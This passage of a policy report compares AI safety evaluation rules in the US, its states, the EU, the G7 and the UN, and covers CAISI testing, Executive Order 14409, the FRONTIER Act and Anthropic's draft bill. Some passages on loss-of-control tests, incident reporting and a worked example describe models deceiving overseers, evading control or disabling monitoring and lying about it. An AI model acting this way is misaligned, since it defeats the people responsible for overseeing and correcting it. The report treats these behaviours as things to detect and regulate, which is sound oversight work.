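# National and international AI safety evaluation rules, and what their fragmentation means for developers

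## What is a safety evaluation regime, and what does fragmentation mean?

AI safety evaluation rules are the laws, pledges and guidelines under which governments test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, or get their developers to do so. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan with the other G7 countries, and the United Nations have each begun to build such rules. These efforts started at different times, have different legal powers and address somewhat different dangers. The rules apply to only a few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which tend to release the same model in many countries at once, so one model can fall under several sets of rules.

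The models in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A single general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate other software. Because "frontier" is a relative term, laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

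Compute is fairly easy to count, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do. US federal policy uses capability instead. A June 2026 executive order covers models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability but does not publicly define them, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company can therefore work out from its own records whether a new model crosses the European compute threshold, but it depends on the government to tell it whether the model crosses the US capability threshold.

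### What a test measures

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge the risk of harm. Governments broadly agree on which harms matter. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) singled out misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with growing autonomy and loss of control. They also acknowledged the danger of users removing a model's safeguards. The main kinds of test correspond to these risks.

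Capability tests for misuse measure how much a model could help someone trying to do harm. To test hacking, an evaluator can put the model in a simulated computer network and instruct it to break in. Nobody can responsibly run an equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons, so evaluators use substitutes, such as expert questions about laboratory procedure or trials that compare how far novices get with and without the model's help.

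Tests of autonomy and loss of control examine the model's own conduct, including whether it can carry out a long project without supervision and whether it would deceive its overseers or get around restrictions on what it may access. The "tends to do" part of the definition matters here because a model may be able to cheat but rarely do so. Evaluators typically build a situation in which cheating would give the model an advantage and watch what it does.

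In a safeguard test, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to prompt the model into giving help it should refuse. If anyone can download the model, an attacker can also alter the model itself until it no longer refuses ("abliteration").

A model can get an alarming score on a capability test even if the released product refuses nearly every dangerous request. This is because evaluators usually turn safeguards off when measuring capability, since a refusal would otherwise look like inability. A regulator who sees only the capability result or only the safeguard result therefore has incomplete information about the product's risk.

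Suppose an evaluator sets a model 40 hacking exercises. Each one hides a short string of text that only a successful break-in reveals, and the model recovers 26 of the strings, a score of 65%. If the exercises were new to the model and the scoring was sound, the model can do those 26 under the test conditions. It might also be able to do some of the other 14 with more attempts, more time or better tools. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "capability elicitation", and doing it badly produces falsely reassuring scores. Successes in a test like this are therefore better evidence than failures, although a developer would want to cite the failures as a sign of safety. The score also doesn't measure how the model would fare against a real company's network with defenders on watch, or how often the released product would agree to try.

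A second evaluator could also run the same exercises and get a different result, because settings and scoring criteria both affect it. The first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the EU, covers both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member, described that guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

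### Duty, standard and test

A safety evaluation regime is the set of rules, bodies and tests through which an authority evaluates models, or makes others evaluate them, and acts on the results. A score has no consequences until somebody decides what to do about it. INESIA, the French member of the Network, therefore advises evaluators with limited time and computing power to start by asking which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. In an evaluation regime, an authority settles at least some of these questions in advance.

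A regime can have three layers, which are easy to confuse, partly because people call all of them "frameworks". The legal duty determines who must evaluate, for which risks, when, and whom they must inform. The technical standard covers how to choose the tasks, how many attempts to allow, how to score the answers, and what to record. The test is the set of tasks, together with a particular run of it on a particular model.

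The EU AI Act imposes a duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not supply the tests themselves, such as hacking exercises, or set a pass mark. The Network's guidance belongs to the layer of standards, as does AI 800-2, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on which the Network built. Both can help an evaluator choose a suitable benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but neither requires anyone to run it. Laws and policies often come before the standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", but the Network did not finish its first guidance until July 2026.

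A regime may also lack the top layer. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the White House issued in June, provides for a classified benchmark and a process for applying it, but does not require any developer to take part. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. That seems a fair worry about any test whose designer also judges the results, and secrecy makes it harder to answer. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

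How much extra work two regimes create for a developer depends largely on which parts of them differ. Two countries may impose separate duties but accept the same test report, which adds mostly paperwork. If they impose the same duty but set different standards for meeting it, the developer may have to run all the tests again.

### What binds and what does not

Binding law lets an authority penalise those who break it. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government, with no such penalty for breaking it. Scientific advice is weaker still, because nobody has promised to follow it. The four efforts rank roughly as follows on this scale.

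- The United States relies on voluntary commitments at the federal level, while California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
- The European Union has binding law, which the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces for general-purpose models.
- Japan and the G7 work mainly through cooperation and voluntary commitment, above all the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for advanced AI with a reporting framework run through the OECD.
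- The United Nations offers scientific advice and a place for governments to talk, and its scientific panel has no power over developers.

These positions describe legal form, and practice can differ from it. In June 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the new federal arrangement gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Six months later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Both descriptions may be right, because companies may feel unable to refuse a review that the order leaves voluntary. The legal form still matters because a company that turns down a request breaks no law, and a later administration can drop the practice without asking Congress.

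Rules also move along the scale. A technical standard usually starts as advice and gains force once a law refers to it. In the EU, a developer who follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, is presumed to comply with the law. California's SB 53 takes another route. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. This makes companies accountable for policies that used to be private.

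The wording used to describe safety commitments can mislead. In September 2026, six developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, makes the accord sound close to law.

### Four forms of fragmentation

Fragmentation means that several regimes apply to the same model without a common set of rules. Having many regimes isn't enough to cause it, since ten authorities that shared one standard and accepted each other's results would give a developer little trouble. Fragmentation takes four forms, each illustrated here with an invented example.

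| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The same test done twice | Two national institutes each run the same hacking exercises on a model before its release. |
| Divergence | Different tests for the same risk | One authority judges biological risk by expert questions, another by a trial with novices. |
| Conflict | Meeting one rule breaks another | One regulator demands the full results of a test that another government has classified. |
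| Gap | No regime covers the risk | A company uses a dangerous model only in-house, and every rule takes effect on release. |

Under duplication and divergence, a developer with enough staff and time can still comply with every rule. Duplication can also be useful, since a second evaluation can expose a mistake in the first. Under conflict, the developer has to break one of the rules, obtain an exemption or stay out of a market. A gap places no burden on the developer, at least until something goes wrong, but it leaves the public at risk. Companies would therefore probably complain often about the other three forms and rarely about gaps, so evidence from industry may understate the problem of gaps.

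Real cases seldom fit the table neatly. In October 2026, after reports that the White House had restricted Britain's access to new American models, the British AI minister confirmed that the country would keep its early access for safety testing, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. If such a restriction had held, fewer outsiders would have examined the models, but developers would not have faced a legal conflict, because British testing before release is voluntary. If Britain made that testing a legal duty, the same restriction would create a legal conflict.

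### From Bletchley to December 2026

Most of these regimes developed within about three years. Two days before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on frontier AI, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) and the G7 published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct.

- November 2023: governments including the United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
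- May 2024: companies make the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- November 2024: national institutes hold the first meeting of what is now the International Network.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: Japan enacts its AI law, the basis for the national AI plan that Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* describes.
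- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models.
- August 2025: the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly creates its scientific panel on AI.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.
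- June 2026: G7 leaders promise closer cooperation, the subject of iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.
- July 2026: the International Network completes its first guidance for evaluators.
- August 2026: the White House finalises its voluntary framework, which covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.
- 23 September 2026: the UN Security Council holds a meeting on AI.
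- 29 September 2026: the White House presents its accord with six developers alongside a further executive order, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
- 9 November 2026: nine governments, Japan's among them but not that of the United States, and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration, a voluntary commitment to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models.
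- 3 December 2026: the White House publishes the first deadlines under its accord, including the hiring of an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.
- 4 December 2026: members of Congress have three proposals on the table, one of them still a discussion draft, that would let the federal government block dangerous models, by the count of Hashim and colleagues.

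## What does the US federal government test, and on what authority?

The federal government tests frontier models in two ways, both voluntary for developers. CAISI, an office within the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, examines models under agreements with individual companies. A classified process under Executive Order 14409 measures models' hacking ability. Neither process gives the government power to stop a release. Several bills in Congress would create that power, but they differ considerably on how hard it should be to use.

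### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST around the time of Executive Order 14110. The order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The institute, however, got its access to models through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the requirements ended but the agreements remained.

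The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI later renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and developing best practice, so it both examines these companies and helps them.

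### How a CAISI test works

Federal testing is based on the agreement, which covers pre-deployment testing, assessment after release, and joint research. NIST's announcement gives no deadline for handing over a model, no minimum testing period and no pass mark.

The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Access without full safeguards is probably the most valuable thing the agreements provide, since refusals would otherwise hide much of what the model can do.

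CAISI's evaluators look for capabilities that bear on national security. Staff from other agencies may join them, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Classified environments matter for some weapons risks because evaluators can't write realistic questions about classified information, or judge the answers, on an ordinary office network.

Results go first to the government and the developer. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on evaluations. CAISI has published some of its evaluations, but NIST did not promise in its announcement to publish any particular result, and the public has no evident right to see one.

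CAISI cannot delay or block a release. If a test result is alarming, CAISI can tell the company, which can then fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements".

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a substantial number for a voluntary scheme, and the evaluations of unreleased models show that companies do provide early access. The total is weaker evidence about safety, because it may include assessments made after release and doesn't show how long CAISI had with each model or whether any company changed its plans as a result.

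When testing is voluntary, an evaluator has some reason to avoid antagonizing a developer whose cooperation it will need for the next model. But a company might share more with a partner than with a regulator, and its lawyers would hesitate to give a model without safeguards to an agency that could fine it. Outsiders cannot easily judge which effect is larger while so many of the results stay private.

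### The classified process under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a second process. The National Security Agency (NSA) acts for War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) acts for Homeland Security. The order includes NIST only as a body to consult and does not mention CAISI.

According to the text the White House published, a developer who chooses to take part follows up to three steps. The developer first asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one above the classified threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of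 critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The order's 30-day period runs up to a model's release to other trusted partners, though accounts of the order often describe it as a wait before public release. If a company wanted to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027 and release it to the public on 1 April, the government's window could open on 30 January, 61 days before the public launch. This would affect a company that normally gives partners a long head start more than one that releases to everybody at once.

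All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* describes the clause as explicitly forbidding that approach. The clause is narrower than that, because it only stops agencies from reading a licensing power into Section 3, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. Under Section 5(c), the order gives a developer no right to sue over a designation it thinks is wrong.

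Some of those involved wanted to make testing mandatory, but David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, secured both the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). An earlier draft, which the president shelved, would have invited companies to provide access for 90 days. AI companies disagreed about that draft. The Washington Times (2026) listed Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks as reported opponents and OpenAI as a reported supporter.

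One limit of the process is its scope. The classified benchmark covers hacking, so biological and chemical risks remain with CAISI. If a company takes part in both processes, two parts of the government may test its model's cyber abilities. The order does not require them to coordinate, though they may do so, perhaps through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The other is secrecy. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes smaller developers' unhappiness that the framework is unpublished, and cites critics who warned that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The complaint has some substance, because early access to a powerful model is worth money and the Federation of American Scientists found no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation wants NIST to publish such criteria. It also proposes that federally funded research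 centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but considers this manageable.

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September added private controls on top, in four layers that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

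- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

Third parties, not the government, carry out this evaluation. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The executive order he signed the same day, which has no bearing on testing, makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

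In early December 2026, then, no executive order or federal statute obliges a developer to submit a frontier model to a federal test.

### The bills before Congress

The main attempt to change this is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The *Washington Examiner* described the FRONTIER Act as legislative text for one part of that draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

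The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Large developers would also need a third party to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework. Very large developers, which the bill identifies by their revenue and development spending, would face ongoing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization".

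According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill's upper two tiers require different checks: an outside party checks whether a large developer complies with its framework, while a verifier judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough. A company can fully comply with a poor policy, and only the second check, which the bill reserves for the biggest companies, would detect that.

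The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. These emergency orders could apply to models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. This would partly close one gap in rules that take effect only on release. The bill would also limit state laws on the same subjects.

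The bill is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before Energy and Commerce. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described goes further and would make government approval a legal condition of release. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). For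 developers, this bill and the FRONTIER Act differ on whether a safety evaluation can ever justify building such a system.

### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft had not been introduced in Congress and had no legal standing, but it shows what one of the companies being tested would accept as law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both rely on outside evaluators and assign oversight to the Commerce Department.

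| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations for very large developers; other competent third parties for large ones | Independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
| Licence | Yes, for verifiers of very large developers | No; evaluators certify themselves |
| How the government blocks a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order | The Commerce Department asks a federal court for an order |
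| What it must show | An imminent catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on a similar scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control |

The harm thresholds are similar, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* and Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's list of causes is narrower and, according to Politico, leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Most of the argument since October has been about the evaluators and the court.

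Under Anthropic's draft, developers may pay the evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects auditors without licences to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The payment rule does little to prevent this, because an evaluator paid the same fee for a harsh report as for a kind one can still expect to lose next year's contract if the report is harsh. A licence that an authority can withdraw gives the evaluator a reason not to be too lenient, though how well this works under the FRONTIER Act will depend on the office that grants the licences.

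Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ in who must act first when the government wants to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that finishes an assessment and concludes that a model could soon help someone release a biological weapon has 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department. The department must then build its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, and take it to court. The model can stay in use in the meantime unless a judge grants an interim order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the model directly, and it would presumably be up to the developer to challenge the decision.

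Hashim reports that the court would also decide every question anew, "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He argued that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

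Requiring a judge's approval has some merit, because an emergency power held by one cabinet secretary is open to abuse. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Hashim quotes, made the same point as a criticism, saying that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears that government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. But the case for judicial review does not justify the rest of the design. Congress could require a court order and also tell the court to weigh both kinds of harm, or let it give some weight to a qualified evaluator's findings.

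Hashim's other main objection is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress. This seems a serious defect because models change every few months, and more so if the draft also overrides state laws. He does think the draft handles company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

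Anthropic first defended the draft, with a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and saying the company had advocated them since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the criticism Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino also said that the draft had gone to a small number of offices, that it left out some things the company would like to see in law, and that some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a bill in circulation to be what its author is asking for. By that argument, the missing provisions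 matter as much as the badly worded ones. Cimino suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but this was much vaguer than his promise about state laws.

### Britain's access to American models

US testing also affects who else may test. In October 2026, several media outlets reported that the US had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had assessed them. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, then said in a London speech that his government had worked closely with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He said the institute had access to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was withholding from the public over safety concerns. The AFP report in Japan Today called this a reversal of the US position.

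Narayan confirmed that Britain would see models before the public does, which could be true even if American testers go first, as was reportedly requested. A British team might get a model after the Americans have finished but before release, with less time to test it. In the words AFP quoted, Narayan did not say whether the two institutes would get access at the same time, or whether the arrangement covers every company.

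One objection developers reportedly raised to the 90-day draft of the executive order was that such a long American window might prevent them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. The 30-day version reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a foreign institute counts as a trusted partner, a company following the framework would give it access only after the American window. The order does not make clear whether foreign institutes qualify, and there are no public criteria for deciding.

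The episode suggests that national security can limit foreign testing without any new law. Britain's access depends on the cooperation of companies, most of them American, which have strong reasons to comply with their own government's requests. An ally can negotiate over such requests, as Britain apparently did, but classification is harder to get around. If the NSA's benchmark and results stay secret, a British evaluator with the same model may still be unable to repeat the American test or learn why the model passed or failed. The United States also did not join the Paris Declaration in November, so its cooperation with foreign testers still relies on arrangements like this one, which either government can change.

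## What do US states require, and can federal law override them?

The federal government tests frontier models only when their developers agree, but California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws for the largest developers. These laws require them to publish and follow a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments with each release, and report serious incidents. None of the laws requires a particular test or a regulator's approval before release. Congress could override all three by statute, but the president cannot do so by executive order alone.

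In early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

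*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover the fine-tuned model.

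Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but in all three states the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model, withhold a report of a serious incident and face no fine under these clauses. California's legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but low revenue doesn't mean a company is behind.

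### Must a developer evaluate its models?

State law requires large developers to disclose how they evaluate their models and to follow what they disclose, but it lets them choose the tests. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk from models it uses only in-house.

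"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The developer can instead include this information in a system card, the technical document usually published alongside a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of risk from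 internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, so a developer that made no such assessment would have nothing to send.

The duty to evaluate therefore depends mostly on the company's own framework. A developer that promises to test for biological-weapons risk before each release and then skips the test has broken the law. If the framework promises only a short questionnaire, SB 53 sets no minimum standard that the state could use to judge it inadequate. But the company would have to publish its weak policy, and customers and journalists could then criticise it.

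A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the developer could apparently relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and wait until 31 March to publish and explain the change. It would still have to publish a transparency report on 2 March, and the law would still forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

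The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which means letting an outside party use, alter or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving a model to CAISI for testing does not count, because SB 53 exempts access that is mainly for development or evaluation. It is less clear whether giving access to "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409 counts. An electricity company that uses a model to find weaknesses in its own network is arguably using it in the ordinary sense. If so, California's report would be due when the partner gets access, perhaps weeks before the public launch.

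The developer could redact details that threaten national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This exception may cover a CAISI agreement that keeps results confidential. New York and Illinois have no such exception, so a developer there would have to rely on its right to redact.

### Incident reports and penalties

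All three laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, access to or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

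Only the last covers a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. That seems a serious omission, since a warning is most useful before the thief uses the model.

California ordinarily gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

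Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has been disabling its monitoring and lying about it, but no one is in immediate danger. New York and Illinois would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and California by 16 March. The required contents are almost identical, so the company could write one report by Thursday and send it to every recipient.

California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. The fines alone are unlikely to deter a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release, although several violations could add up and a public lawsuit would also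 do damage.

### How New York came to follow California

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that this version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

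The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the first version of the article and substitutes a new one. The new version's definitions, thresholds, framework subjects and transparency reports follow SB 53 almost word for word. MultiState notes that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts but keeps the 72-hour deadline. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes audits as a condition of deployment, but the amended text doesn't require them.

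New York added some requirements of its own. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act does not let the office reject a company on safety grounds. However, the office can make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

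Illinois made the largest addition with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

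The audit covers compliance with the act, so a company that follows a poor framework could still get a good report. Illinois bars payment that depends on the audit's result. This rule has the same weakness as its counterpart in Anthropic's draft federal bill, but Illinois at least forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
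|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
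| Whistleblower protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

California has since moved towards outside assessment too, but without adding a duty to hire an auditor to SB 53's disclosure duties. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" from 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). CIO Dive reported that he signed AB 1405 on the same day, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

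### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

SB 53 lets a developer meet a state duty by following a federal standard, but only under the law's section on incident reporting.

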